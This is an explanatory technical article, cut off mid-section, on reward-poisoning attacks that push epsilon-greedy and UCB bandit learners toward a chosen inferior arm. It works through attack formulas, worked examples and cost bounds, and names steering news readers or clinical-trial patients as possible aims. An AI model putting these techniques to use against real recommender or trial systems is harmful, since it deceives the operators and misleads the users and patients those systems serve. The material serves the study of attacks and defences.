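# Reward-poisoning attacks built for epsilon-greedy and UCB bandits, and what they assume about the learner

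## Bandit learners and an attacker who alters their rewards

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm chooses from a fixed set of options in each round and receives a reward that varies by chance. It does not see the rewards the other options would have given. To collect as much reward as possible over many rounds, it has to learn which option is best while it is already collecting rewards. The name comes from the slot machine, a "one-armed bandit" in American slang. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a gambler facing many such machines who must decide where to put the next coin. Clinical trials were the original motivation for the problem in 1933. Today bandit algorithms are used to place advertisements, lay out web pages and recommend articles.

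Such an algorithm learns only from the rewards it receives, so anyone who can change them before they arrive can change what it learns. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented the first such attacks on two popular algorithms, epsilon-greedy and UCB, that do not require the attacker to know beforehand how rewarding any option is. The paper designs a separate attack for each algorithm, and each attack relies on how that algorithm explores. How much, then, does an attacker have to know about the algorithm, and what happens if the attacker guesses wrong?

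### The bandit problem

In the stochastic bandit problem, an algorithm (the learner) repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms. Each arm i has a fixed mean reward μ_i, which the learner does not know. In round t, the learner chooses, or pulls, an arm I_t and receives a random reward drawn from that arm's distribution independently of earlier rounds. The total number of rounds, T, is called the horizon.

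Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated the articles on Yahoo's front page as arms in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0, so an article's mean reward is its click-through rate. Their system also used information about each reader. Without that information, and with a fixed pool of articles, the problem is the plain bandit described here. As an example, suppose a news site has a million visitors and three articles, with click-through rates of 6%, 4% and 2%.

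The analysis needs a limit on how noisy the rewards can be. The usual assumption is that rewards are sub-Gaussian with noise level σ, which means the chance of a reward far from its mean falls off at least as fast as it would under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For rewards between 0 and 1, such as clicks, σ = 1/2 is always large enough.

The standard yardstick for a learner is regret, the reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the highest mean and N_i(T) the number of times the learner has pulled arm i, then

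regret = Σ_i (μ* − μ_i) · E[N_i(T)].

A site that picks articles at random gets an average click rate of 4% instead of 6%, so it loses about 20,000 clicks over the million visitors. A good learner does much better in the long run. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) cite Lai and Robbins's proof that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and they give simple algorithms that keep regret to that rate at every point in time. Logarithmic growth is slow. Going from one million visitors to ten million raises log T only from 13.8 to 16.1.

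The learner has to compromise between exploitation and exploration. If it only exploits, always pulling the arm with the best average so far, it can get stuck on an inferior arm. On the news site, the first article to receive a click keeps a positive average from then on, while the others stay at zero and are never shown again. In roughly one case in six, that article will be the worst one. A learner that keeps exploring by trying every arm avoids this problem but wastes rounds on arms it already has good reason to think inferior.

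### Epsilon-greedy and UCB

Epsilon-greedy separates the two activities. It pulls every arm once, and from then on, in round t:

- with probability ε_t it pulls an arm at random, each of the K arms being equally likely;
- otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest observed average, μ̂_i(t−1).

If ε_t stays constant, the learner keeps wasting the same share of rounds, and regret grows in proportion to T. The usual remedy is to set ε_t = cK/t, capped at 1, where c is a constant. Each arm is then pulled at random with probability c/t in round t, so its expected number of random pulls over T rounds is about c log T.

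In the original version by Auer and colleagues, the schedule is cK/(d²t), where d is a lower bound on the gap between the two highest mean rewards. The learner has to know d in advance. On the news site, d is at most 0.02. With c = 5, about the level at which their bound becomes useful, the site would show each article at random about 53,500 times in a million visits. In their experiments, no single c worked reasonably well on all the reward distributions they tried, and performance dropped quickly when c was badly tuned.

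UCB, short for upper confidence bound, has no separate exploration rounds. After pulling every arm once it always pulls the arm with the highest index

μ̂_i(t−1) + 3σ√(log t / N_i(t−1)).

The first term is the arm's observed average. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for an arm the learner has seldom tried. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner works out how good each arm could plausibly be, given the data, and acts as if the most favourable case were true. Their general bonus for sub-Gaussian rewards is σ√(2α log t / N_i), where α sets the width of the plausible range, and α = 4.5 gives the version above.

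With σ = 1/2 and t = 10,000, the bonus is 0.46 for an article with 100 showings and 0.05 for one with 9,000. An arm's bonus shrinks when the learner pulls it and grows slowly, with log t, when the learner doesn't, so the learner eventually tries every arm again. It largely stops pulling an inferior arm once twice the arm's bonus is smaller than its shortfall g against the best arm. That takes at most about 36σ² log T / g² pulls, which is logarithmic in T but can still be a large number, such as some 78,000 showings of the 2% article in a million visits.

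Epsilon-greedy and UCB differ in what triggers exploration, and this difference is important to an attacker. Epsilon-greedy explores on a preset schedule. Rewards affect neither how often it chooses at random nor which arm it then picks, so Li and colleagues call its exploration "unguided". An attacker who alters rewards can control only what the learner does in its exploitation rounds. UCB explores based on each arm's average reward and how often it has been pulled, and it always makes the same choice given the same history. Altered rewards change the averages, so an attacker can influence when UCB next tries an arm, and can keep UCB from trying it for a long time by lowering its average far enough.

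### The attack, round by round

Jun and colleagues place the attacker between the world and the learner. The learner aims for low regret. The attacker has picked out one inferior arm, the target arm, and wants the learner to pull it almost always. By convention the target is arm K. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner pulls an arm I_t.
2. The world draws the true reward r_t^0 from that arm's distribution.
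3. The attacker sees both I_t and r_t^0, and chooses a number α_t.
4. The learner receives r_t = r_t^0 − α_t and takes it for the true reward.

A positive α_t lowers the reward and a negative one raises it. The attacker remembers all earlier rounds, and both the attacker and the learner know the noise level σ. The attacker has an advantage because it acts after seeing the learner's choice. Jun and colleagues discuss work from the same year by Lykouris and colleagues, who studied a weaker attacker that has to prepare changes for all the arms before the learner picks one.

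An attacker could plausibly get into this position, because large recommendation systems choose the arm, collect the reward and update the policy in separate components. The attacker could alter rewards where the system matches each click with its article, or where it sends the matched records to the learning component. Jun and colleagues give the example of someone who makes a news site show readers of one political camp only articles that reinforce or change their opinion, or who hides an important article from them. In a clinical trial, the same method could steer most patients towards one treatment.

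Reward poisoning is easy to confuse with the older "adversarial" bandit setting, in which an opponent sets the rewards the learner really earns. Regret in that setting compares the learner's earnings with what it could have earned from those same rewards. A poisoning attacker instead falsifies the rewards the learner observes, so they no longer match what it really earns. If the news site ends up showing its 2% article to nearly everyone, it loses about 40,000 real clicks per million visitors, even though that article looks best in its own records.

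The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ_t |α_t|. An attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds, written T − o(T), and the cost grows more slowly than T. Without the limit on cost, an attacker could rewrite every reward. The cost of the 2018 attacks grows only with log T against a learner with the usual settings.

### Why the attacker lowers the other arms

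An attacker can make an inferior arm look best by raising its rewards, as sellers do when they buy five-star reviews for their own products, or by lowering the rewards of the other arms. In the setting of Jun and colleagues, lowering the others' rewards is better because it requires less total change over a long run. An attacker who raises the target arm's rewards must alter them whenever the learner pulls it, and in a successful attack the learner pulls it nearly every time. On the news site, the attacker would have to add more than 0.04 to almost every reward, for a total of more than 40,000 over a million visits, and the total would keep growing in proportion to T. An attacker who lowers the other arms' rewards makes changes only when the learner pulls one of those arms, which happens less often the better the attack works. In simulations on both learners, Jun and colleagues confirmed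 that the total change grows linearly with T when the attacker raises the target's rewards and logarithmically when the attacker lowers the others'.

The argument depends on being able to push a reward as low as necessary, in any round. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add fake records to the log from which a UCB learner starts, and whose fake rewards must lie in the valid range. If the target's true mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the attacker cannot push its rivals' averages far enough below it, and must also raise the target's average. The attack that needs the fewest fake records then uses about two thirds of them to raise the target. Because genuine rewards dilute the fake ones over the whole run, the number of fake records grows as T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), much faster than in a logarithmic attack.

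### Two simple attacks

With unrestricted rewards, an attacker who knew the true means would have an easy job. Write Δ_i for the reward gap of arm i, the amount by which its mean exceeds that of the target arm, or zero if it does not. In what Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack, the attacker picks a surplus η > 0 and, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, lowers the reward by

α_t = max{μ_i − μ_K + η, 0}.

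The learner now faces a bandit problem in which every other arm has a mean at least η below the target's. Any learner with logarithmic regret will pull each of those arms only about log T times. The attacker alters rewards only on those pulls, so the expected total alteration is of the order of log T times the sum of the per-arm reductions. The argument relies only on the learner's regret guarantee, so it holds whatever the selection rule.

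A larger surplus η means a larger change to each reward, but against UCB it also reduces the number of pulls in proportion to η². On the news site, with σ = 1/2, a surplus of 0.1 means lowering the first article's reward by 0.14 and the second's by 0.12. By the pull count given earlier, UCB would show each of them at most about 12,400 times in a million visits, for a total change of about 3,200. With a surplus of 1, the limit falls to about 124 showings each and the total change to about 256. Jun and colleagues calculate that an attacker who knows T should let the surplus grow like √(log T), and that the total change then grows at the same slow rate. However, with a surplus of 1 or more, a click on either article would have to be recorded as a negative number.

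The constant attack needs less information. The attacker subtracts the same amount A from the reward of every non-target arm, whatever its mean. Jun and colleagues proved that against a learner with logarithmic regret, this attack succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap, max_i Δ_i, and that the total change to the rewards is then on the order of A log T. In their test with two arms of means 1 and 0 over 10,000 rounds, both epsilon-greedy and UCB switched to the target arm when A was 1.2 but stayed with the better arm when A was 0.8.

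If the attacker guesses too low, the attack fails and the changes to the rewards keep adding up. On the news site, A = 0.03 would leave the first article with an apparent rate of 3%, still above the target's 2%. The learner would eventually settle on the first article, and the attacker would keep lowering its reward by 0.03 in nearly every round without gaining anything.

Guessing too high is safer, and may be easy when rewards have known limits. The gap between two click-through rates can't exceed 1, for example, so any A above 1 is large enough. The drawback is that the attacker changes each reward by more than necessary, and how much this adds to the total change depends on the learner. Epsilon-greedy makes its random pulls regardless, so an attacker who subtracts 1 where 0.05 would have been enough makes twenty times the necessary change on each of them. Against UCB, a larger A also reduces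 the number of pulls the attacker has to alter, which partly or wholly offsets the larger change per pull. When rewards have no known limits, as in the general sub-Gaussian case, no value of A is certain to be large enough.

### Not knowing the means, and not knowing the algorithm

An attacker may not know the arms' mean rewards or which algorithm the learner runs. The oracle attack requires complete knowledge of the relevant means, but almost none of the algorithm beyond the fact that its regret is low. The constant attack still requires an upper bound on the gaps between the means. Jun and colleagues wanted an attack that is sure to succeed without knowledge of the means, and that adapts the total change in rewards to the actual gaps, so that the attacker does not alter rewards more than necessary when the arms are close together. They found one for epsilon-greedy and another for UCB, but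 each is specific to its algorithm because the proof that it works uses that algorithm's selection rule. Later authors looked for universal attacks, which would work on any learner with low regret.

An attacker who does not know the means has to estimate them, and is well placed to do so. The attacker sees every reward before changing it and can keep a clean average for each arm, next to the falsified one that the learner holds. A clean average can still be off by chance, particularly early on. To bound the error, Jun and colleagues use a confidence width that depends on the number of pulls N:

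β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log( π²KN² / (3δ) ) ).

Here δ is the failure probability the attacker will accept. With probability greater than 1 − δ, every arm's clean average stays within β(N) of the arm's true mean in every round, where N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm so far.

The logarithm takes this form because the guarantee must cover every arm and every round. For a single arm after a fixed number of pulls N, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean) implies that the chance of an error of β(N) or more is at most 6δ/(π²KN²). The sum of 1/N² over all N is π²/6, so adding these bounds over all pull counts and all K arms gives δ. The attacker needs a guarantee this broad because the learner decides when to pull which arm, and a single run of unusual rewards at any point could make the attack fail.

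For the three articles, with σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, β(1,000) is about 0.098. After a thousand showings, the attacker knows an article's click-through rate only to within about ten percentage points, which is more than any of the gaps on the site. Reducing β to 0.012 takes about 100,000 showings. β(N) resembles UCB's exploration bonus, but only the attacker uses it. It also has no log t term, and for δ up to 1/2 it always shrinks as pulls accumulate.

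The attacker does not alter the target arm's rewards, so the learner's average for that arm is also unaltered. After N pulls, this average is less than β(N) above the arm's true mean, and it will never later be as much as β(N) below that mean. The average will therefore never fall by as much as 2β(N) from its current value. If the attacker lowers another arm's average to 2β(N) below the target's, the attacker can be confident, without knowing either mean, that a run of poor rewards on the target will not reverse their order.

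## The attack on epsilon-greedy

An attacker cannot influence epsilon-greedy's random pulls, so Jun and colleagues aim to make the learner pull the target arm in every exploitation round. In those rounds the learner picks the arm with the highest average recorded reward, so the attack must keep the target's average the highest at the end of every round.

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, found the same limit in a simpler problem. Their attacker edits a stored batch of rewards once, just before the learner updates, to make the learner pull the target arm in the next round. Whatever the edits, an epsilon-greedy learner still picks another arm with probability ε(K−1)/K. Liu and Shroff accept this failure rate and point out that the attacker can wait until ε has fallen.

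Almost any margin is enough for a single edit, and Liu and Shroff used 0.001 in their experiments. The online attack needs a larger margin because the learner keeps collecting rewards from the target arm for thousands of rounds, the attacker doesn't change those rewards, and the target's average has to stay the highest throughout. Jun and colleagues therefore use a margin of 2β.

### The size of each change

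Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker makes sure that the arm's recorded average ends the round at

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)),

where N_K(t) is the number of times the learner has pulled the target so far. The attacker uses the smallest reduction that achieves this. After a reduction of α_t, the learner's new average for arm i is

μ̂_i(t) = [N_i(t−1)·μ̂_i(t−1) + r_t^0 − α_t] / N_i(t).

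Putting this into the condition and solving for α_t gives

α_t = max{ N_i(t−1)·μ̂_i(t−1) + r_t^0 − N_i(t)·[μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t))], 0 }.

The first two terms add up to the total reward the learner would have on record for arm i if the attacker left this reward alone. The last term is the highest total that the condition allows. The attacker subtracts any excess from the reward. The formula does not contain the true means or the exploration probability ε_t. It also does not contain the horizon T, so the attacker can start without knowing how long the learner will run.

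Jun and colleagues assume that the learner pulls the target arm first when it tries every arm once at the start. The attacker can then compare the other arms with the target's average reward from round 2 onwards. They say the results also hold for any other order, with more complicated notation.

### A worked example

In this example, two arms have true means 1 and 0, the second arm is the target, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025. Every true reward equals its arm's mean, to keep the arithmetic simple. The learner pulls the target in round 1 and the better arm in round 2. It then exploits the target in every round except 50, 1,000 and 20,000, when it explores at random and pulls the better arm.

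| Round | Margin 2β(N_K) | Reduction α_t | Reward the learner records | Arm's new average | Attack cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.37 | −0.15 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 3.12 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 4.04 |

The first reduction is the largest. After one target reward, β(1) is 0.334, so the attacker must lower the better arm's reward by the full gap of 1 plus a margin of 0.67. By round 50, the learner has pulled the target 48 times and the margin has shrunk to 0.15. The better arm's average is −0.67, well below what the attack now requires, so the attacker can let the learner record a reward of 0.37. Later reductions approach the true gap of 1 as this surplus runs out.

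The total amount the attacker must subtract also depends on when the learner explores. With ε_t = 1/t, there is a one-in-six chance that the learner picks the better arm again in round 3, when it has seen only one reward from the target arm. The attacker would then have to subtract 1.67 a second time.

With a smaller gap, the first reduction can be enough for several later pulls. If the better arm's mean is 0.1 instead of 1, the attacker subtracts 0.77 in round 2. A second pull in round 13 or later then requires no change. If the later pulls are far enough apart, that one reduction is enough for about seven pulls.

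### Why the target stays on top

Jun and colleagues prove by induction that the target arm has the strictly highest average at the end of every round from round K on. The proof assumes that every arm's clean average stays within β of its true mean, which holds with probability greater than 1 − δ.

By the end of the first K rounds, the attacker has made every other arm's average at least 2β(1) lower than the target's. If the target is ahead at the end of round t−1, the learner can pull another arm in round t only at random. The attacker then lowers that arm's average as far as necessary, and the other averages don't change.

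If the learner instead pulls the target, the attacker does nothing and the target's average may fall. For any other arm i, let t′ be the last round in which the learner pulled it. Its average has not changed since, so it is still at most μ̂_K(t′) − 2β(N_K(t′)). As explained earlier, the target's average never falls as far as 2β(N_K(t′)) below its value in round t′. Arm i's average is therefore still below the target's, and the learner will pull the target again if the next round is an exploitation round.

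A margin of one β would not give this guarantee. Suppose the first few target rewards happen to be high, so that the target's average is almost β above its true mean. The attacker would then leave arm i's average only just below that true mean. As the target's average drifted back towards its true mean, it could easily dip below arm i's average, and the learner would start exploiting arm i. The attacker could lower arm i again as soon as that happened, so the attack might well still succeed. But the attacker would then have to alter rewards from exploitation pulls as well as random ones, so the number of random pulls alone would no longer limit the attack cost.

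Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, apply the argument for a margin of 2β to a different setting, in which the attacker cannot change genuine rewards and can only add fake records during the run.

### The average cost of a pull

Individual reductions vary a good deal, as the example shows, but their sum has a simple form. The total the learner has on record for arm i is the arm's true total minus everything the attacker has subtracted. Whenever the attacker has to make a change, it brings the arm's average exactly to the permitted level. At the end of such a round, the attacker has therefore subtracted from arm i, in total,

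N_i(t) · [μ̂_i^0(t) − μ̂_K(t) + 2β(N_K(t))],

where μ̂_i^0(t) is the arm's clean average. In the example, the sum after four pulls is 4 × (1 + 0.01) = 4.04, and it would be the same if the second and third pulls had come in other rounds.

Arm i's clean average is less than β(N_i) above its mean, and the target's is less than β(N_K) below its own. The sum is therefore less than

N_i(t) · [Δ_i + β(N_i(t)) + 3β(N_K(t))].

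Two of the three β(N_K) terms come from the margin, and the third allows for the target's observed average falling below its true mean. All the β terms shrink as pulls accumulate, so the average reduction per pull approaches the gap Δ_i. The constant attack subtracts the same amount A however small the gap is. If arm i is no better than the target, Δ_i is zero and only the β terms remain.

Jun and colleagues state this bound for every round, but their derivation covers only rounds in which the attacker makes a change. Between changes, N_K grows and the bound falls, while the amount already subtracted stays the same. In the example, if the learner never pulled the better arm again after round 2, the bound would fall to about 1.35 by round 10,000, although the attacker has already subtracted 1.67. The slip does not affect how the total amount subtracted grows. Replacing 3β(N_K) with 3β(N_i)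 repairs the bound, provided the learner had pulled the target at least as often as arm i when the attacker last made a change. Jun and colleagues make a similar replacement later when deriving the logarithmic growth rate from their main theorem.

### From random pulls to total cost

Since the learner exploits only the target, it pulls other arms only at random, apart from the one initial pull of each. In round t it picks arm i at random with probability ε_t/K, so the expected number of random pulls over the whole run is Σε_t/K. The actual number varies, but the draws are independent and their total variance is less than Σε_t/K. A standard concentration inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner pulls each non-target arm fewer than

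Ñ(T) = Σε_t/K + √( 3 · (Σε_t/K) · log(K/δ) )

times, and pulls the target in all but about Σε_t of the T rounds. The main theorem combines this count with the cost per pull. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the total cost is less than

(Σ_i Δ_i)·Ñ(T) + (K−1)·[ Ñ(T)·β(Ñ(T)) + 3Ñ(T)·β(Ñ_K(T)) ],

where Ñ_K(T) is the corresponding lower limit on the number of target pulls.

Under the usual schedule ε_t = cK/t, the sum Σε_t/K is at most c(log T + 1), so Ñ(T) grows like log T. The gap term is then proportional to log T. The noise terms grow more slowly. Because β(N) shrinks roughly like σ/√N, the product N·β(N) grows only like σ√N, which here means σ√(log T). Leaving out factors of log log T, the total cost is of the order of

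(Σ_i Δ_i)·log T + σK·√(log T).

In a short run with noisy rewards, the second term can be larger than the first. In a long run, the attack cost depends mainly on the gaps. Zuo (2020) later proved in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* that the cost of any successful attack on this learner must grow at least logarithmically.

The theorem applies only once Σε_t has reached K·log(K/δ)/(e−2). With two arms, δ = 0.025 and ε_t = 1/t, that takes about 112,000 rounds. For a gap of 1 and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed upper bound on the attacker's total change to the rewards is then about 17. The learner is expected to have pulled the better arm between six and seven times by then, so the typical total is also between six and seven. The bound is higher mostly because it allows for an unlucky number of random pulls. Jun and colleagues note that a slightly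 looser bound applies without a minimum number of rounds.

### How the exploration schedule determines the cost

The learner chooses only one of the quantities in the theorem, Σε_t. Auer and colleagues' schedule requires the learner to know a lower bound on the gap between the two best arms, which it often doesn't. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses a schedule that doesn't need this bound, in which ε_t falls as t^(−1/3), apart from a factor that depends on K and log t. Under this schedule, the learner explores far more, and its regret is of the order of T^(2/3) instead of log T.

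The attacker's cost rises in the same way. The sum of t^(−1/3) over T rounds is about 1.5·T^(2/3). With two arms and 100,000 rounds, the learner picks the non-target arm at random about 1,600 times, compared with about 6 times when ε_t = 1/t. For a gap of 1, the cost therefore rises from about 6 to about 1,600. The attack still succeeds by the definition used here, because the cost and the number of lost rounds both grow more slowly than T. With a constant ε, both would grow in proportion to T.

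The constants also affect how much the attacker has to remove. On the news site, Auer and colleagues' schedule with c = 5 and d = 0.02 shows each article at random about 53,500 times in a million visits. With σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the margin at the end of the run is about 0.009. The attacker has to remove about 0.049 per showing from the first article and 0.029 from the second, or about 4,100 in total. The site loses about 37,000 real clicks. The small gaps keep each reduction small, but they also make the learner explore more, and the attacker has to reduce the rewards from those extra pulls too.

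Σε_t determines how many records an attacker needs even when the attack uses only fake records. Zeng and colleagues also analyse epsilon-greedy in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, where the attacker adds records to the learner's starting log. For simplicity, they let the attacker write the entire log. Let B be a high-probability upper bound on the number of times the learner picks any one non-target arm at random, roughly Σε_t/K plus an allowance for chance. The attacker adds n_K records with the highest possible reward for the target and n_i records with the lowest possible reward for each other arm.

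In the worst case, the target's fake records are averaged with genuine rewards from T rounds, while another arm's are averaged with genuine rewards from only B pulls. The target's average stays ahead if n_K·n_i > T·B, and the smallest total that satisfies this is about 2√(T(K−1)B) fake records, half of them for the target. Under the 1/t schedule, the total grows like √(TK log T), which is slower than the T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) that the attack on UCB requires when the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward. Under the t^(−1/3) schedule, the total for epsilon-greedy would grow like T^(5/6). In simulations with ε_t = min{1, K/t}, the learner chose the target in every exploitation round.

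### The simulations

Jun and colleagues tested their attack on two arms with normally distributed rewards. The target arm had mean 0, the other arm had a positive mean, and both had standard deviation σ. They set δ = 0.025 and ε_t = 1/t, and ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each.

With σ = 0.1, the average cost rose linearly with log t, and more steeply for larger gaps, as the bound predicts. The researchers then fixed the gap at 1, varied σ, and plotted the logarithm of the cost against log log T. On this plot, a cost proportional to √(log T) has a slope of 1/2 and one proportional to log T has a slope of 1. All the curves approached a slope of 1, though those with larger σ took longer, so the noise term's share of the cost shrinks in long runs.

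Jun and colleagues also counted pulls for a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1. In 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and only 6 times without it. Under attack, it pulled the other arm six times, close to the 5.1 expected from that arm's initial pull and the random pulls alone. The attacker in effect swapped the two arms in the learner's ranking and lost few if any exploitation rounds.

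Liu and Shroff repeated the attack with the same schedule, as a yardstick for their own universal attack, which cost slightly more against epsilon-greedy.

However, the simulated schedule, ε_t = 1/t, makes the learner easy to attack because it produces only a handful of random pulls in the entire run. It corresponds to c = 1/2 with two arms. For a gap of 0.1, the schedule of Auer and colleagues with c = 5 would be ε_t = 1,000/t, capped at 1. Over 100,000 rounds, that learner would pull the better arm at random about 2,800 times, and the attacker would have to subtract about 290 from the rewards in total, compared with around 1 under the simulated schedule. The total would still grow logarithmically.

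## The attack on UCB

UCB makes no random pulls, so an attacker can delay the next pull of a better arm by lowering that arm's average. Jun and colleagues' second attack lowers each non-target arm's average so far below the target's that the arm's exploration bonus takes a long time to make up the difference.

### The attack rule

The learner starts by pulling every arm once, in any order, and the attacker leaves these K rewards alone. From then on, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker makes the smallest reduction that satisfies

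μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t−1) − 2β(N_K(t−1)) − Δ_0.

Δ_0 is a constant that the attacker chooses in advance, not a reward gap, despite the similar symbol. The target's average and pull count are indexed by t−1, but they do not change in round t because the learner pulled arm i. The condition is therefore the one from the epsilon-greedy attack with an added margin of Δ_0, and the attacker calculates the reduction in the same way. This calculation does not use the learner's exploration bonus. The attacker needs the bonus only to choose a sensible Δ_0, and Jun and colleagues need it to prove that the attack works.

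### Why a shrinking margin is not enough

Epsilon-greedy compares only averages when it exploits, so it picks the target however small the target's lead is. The attack therefore still works as the margin 2β(N_K) shrinks towards zero.

Under UCB, the bonus of an arm the learner isn't pulling keeps growing with log t, so it eventually exceeds any margin. The learner then pulls the arm, and the attacker has to restore the margin. The attacker can make these pulls rare but can't eliminate them.

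With 2β(N_K) as the only margin, the learner would pull the non-target arms often. Apart from logarithmic factors, both this margin and the target's own bonus shrink like 1/√N_K. Arm i's bonus has to shrink at the same rate to stay below their sum, so the learner has to keep pulling arm i in proportion to its pulls of the target. With two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the indices balance when the learner has pulled the target about six times as often as the better arm, and about one round in seven would still go to the better arm. The attacker would have to alter the rewards from those rounds, so the attack cost would grow in proportion to T.

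A constant margin changes this. For the learner to return to arm i, the arm's bonus has to exceed at least Δ_0, which requires

log t > N_i·Δ_0²/(9σ²).

Each pull adds the same amount to the right-hand side, so it multiplies the earliest possible round for the next pull by a constant factor. With Δ_0 = σ, this factor is about 1.12, so ten pulls roughly triple the earliest possible round. The number of pulls therefore grows only logarithmically with T.

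### Counting the pulls

The proof compares the two indices at the moment the learner returns to a non-target arm. As in the epsilon-greedy proof, it assumes that every arm's clean average stays within β of its true mean. Suppose the learner pulls arm i in round t and last pulled it in round t′, after the initial K rounds. The arm's average has not changed since t′. Because UCB picks the highest index,

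μ̂_i(t′) + 3σ√(log t / N_i(t′)) ≥ μ̂_K(t−1) + 3σ√(log t / N_K(t−1)).

In round t′, the attacker made sure that μ̂_i(t′) was at most μ̂_K(t′) − 2β(N_K(t′)) − Δ_0. Putting this in and rearranging gives

3σ√(log t / N_i(t′)) − 3σ√(log t / N_K(t−1)) ≥ [μ̂_K(t−1) − μ̂_K(t′) + 2β(N_K(t′))] + Δ_0.

The expression in square brackets can't be negative, because the target's average never falls by as much as 2β(N_K(t′)) from its value in round t′. Arm i's bonus must therefore exceed the target's by at least Δ_0. It follows that the learner has pulled arm i less often than the target. It also follows that arm i's bonus on its own is larger than Δ_0, so that

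N_i(t′) < (9σ²/Δ_0²)·log t.

The pull in round t adds one to this count. Jun and colleagues state the limit as

N_i(T) ≤ 2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²)·log T,

which also covers arms that the learner has pulled only once or twice, where the argument has no earlier altered pull to start from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner pulls the target in all but (K−1) times this many rounds. The corresponding guarantee for epsilon-greedy holds with probability 1 − 2δ, because there the attacker can also be unlucky with the number of random pulls.

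The limit does not depend on the true gap Δ_i. An arm that is far better than the target gets no more pulls than one that is slightly better, because the learner observes only the altered average. In a long run, UCB pulls each better arm about as often as it would pull an arm whose true mean was about Δ_0 below the target's.

### A worked example

Suppose again that two arms have true means 1 and 0, the second is the target, and every true reward equals its arm's mean. Let σ = Δ_0 = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Over ten million rounds, log T is 16.1, so the learner can pull the better arm at most 147 times.

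After one pull of each arm, the better arm has the higher index, so the learner pulls it again in round 3. The attacker now needs a margin of 2β(1) + Δ_0 = 0.62 + 0.1 = 0.72. The learner has already recorded an unaltered reward of 1 for the better arm. To bring the average of its two rewards down to −0.72, the attacker has to subtract 3.45 from the new reward, so the learner records −2.45.

The better arm's bonus is now 0.3·√(log t / 2). It exceeds Δ_0 in round 4, but it has to overcome the whole margin of 0.72, and √(log t) grows so slowly that this takes until around round 129,000. By then, the learner has pulled the better arm only twice, while the theoretical limit has risen to about 108.

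Most of the protection then disappears. The target now has about 129,000 pulls, so 2β has shrunk to 0.004 and the attack rule requires a margin of only 0.104. The very low reward from round 3 carries less weight as new rewards come in. The learner pulls the better arm 91 times in a row, until the bonus is small enough that it picks the target again. The first of these pulls requires no change, but the attacker has to change the reward by about 1.1 on each of the others. After that, the learner returns to the better arm at ever longer intervals.

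| Round | Pulls of the better arm so far | Upper limit on pulls | Attack cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 22 | 3.45 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 105 | 3.45 |
| 130,000 | 93 | 107 | 103 |
| 1,000,000 | 118 | 126 | 130 |
| 10,000,000 | 143 | 147 | 157 |

The theoretical limit is thus far too high for the first hundred thousand rounds and nearly exact later on.

With noisy rewards, the burst could come much earlier or later. The attacker sets the margin in round 3 relative to the target's first reward, which can differ from the target's mean. The burst begins around round 8,000 if that reward is one standard deviation (0.1) above the mean, and around round 3.8 million if it is 0.1 below it.

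Zuo (2020) got similar numbers in an independent experiment that ran this attack for a million rounds with σ = 0.1. The experiment is in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, an earlier version of the paper with the lower bound for epsilon-greedy. The attack cost was 23.6 for a gap of 0.1, 129.4 for a gap of 1 and 247.3 for a gap of 2. Raising the gap from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the reduction on each pull and 117.9 to the total, so the learner must have pulled the better arm about 118 times. The attack costs also fit a margin of Δ_0 = 0.1.

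### The attack cost

The calculation is the same as for epsilon-greedy, with Δ_0 added to the margin. After each change, the attacker has subtracted from arm i, in total,

N_i(t) · [μ̂_i^0(t) − μ̂_K(t) + 2β(N_K(t)) + Δ_0].

Each clean average is within β of its mean, and the learner has pulled arm i no more often than the target, so β(N_K) is at most β(N_i). The total is therefore at most

N_i(t) · [Δ_i + Δ_0 + 4β(N_i(t))].

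This expression only grows as pulls accumulate, so it remains valid between changes. Let P stand for the limit on pulls, 2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²)·log T. Adding up the non-target arms gives the theorem of Jun and colleagues: with probability at least 1 − δ, the total cost is at most

P·Σ_{i<K}(Δ_i + Δ_0) + 4(K−1)·P·β(P).

In the example, the first term is 162 and the second is 26. They add up to a limit of 188, which is about a fifth higher than the 157 the attacker uses.

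The average reduction per pull approaches Δ_i + Δ_0, compared with Δ_i against epsilon-greedy, because the attacker has to maintain the constant margin Δ_0 across all recorded rewards. The larger reduction gives the attacker some control over the number of pulls.

### Choosing the margin

A larger Δ_0 makes each pull more expensive and reduces the number of pulls. Multiplying out the first term of the cost limit for a single arm shows how the two effects compare:

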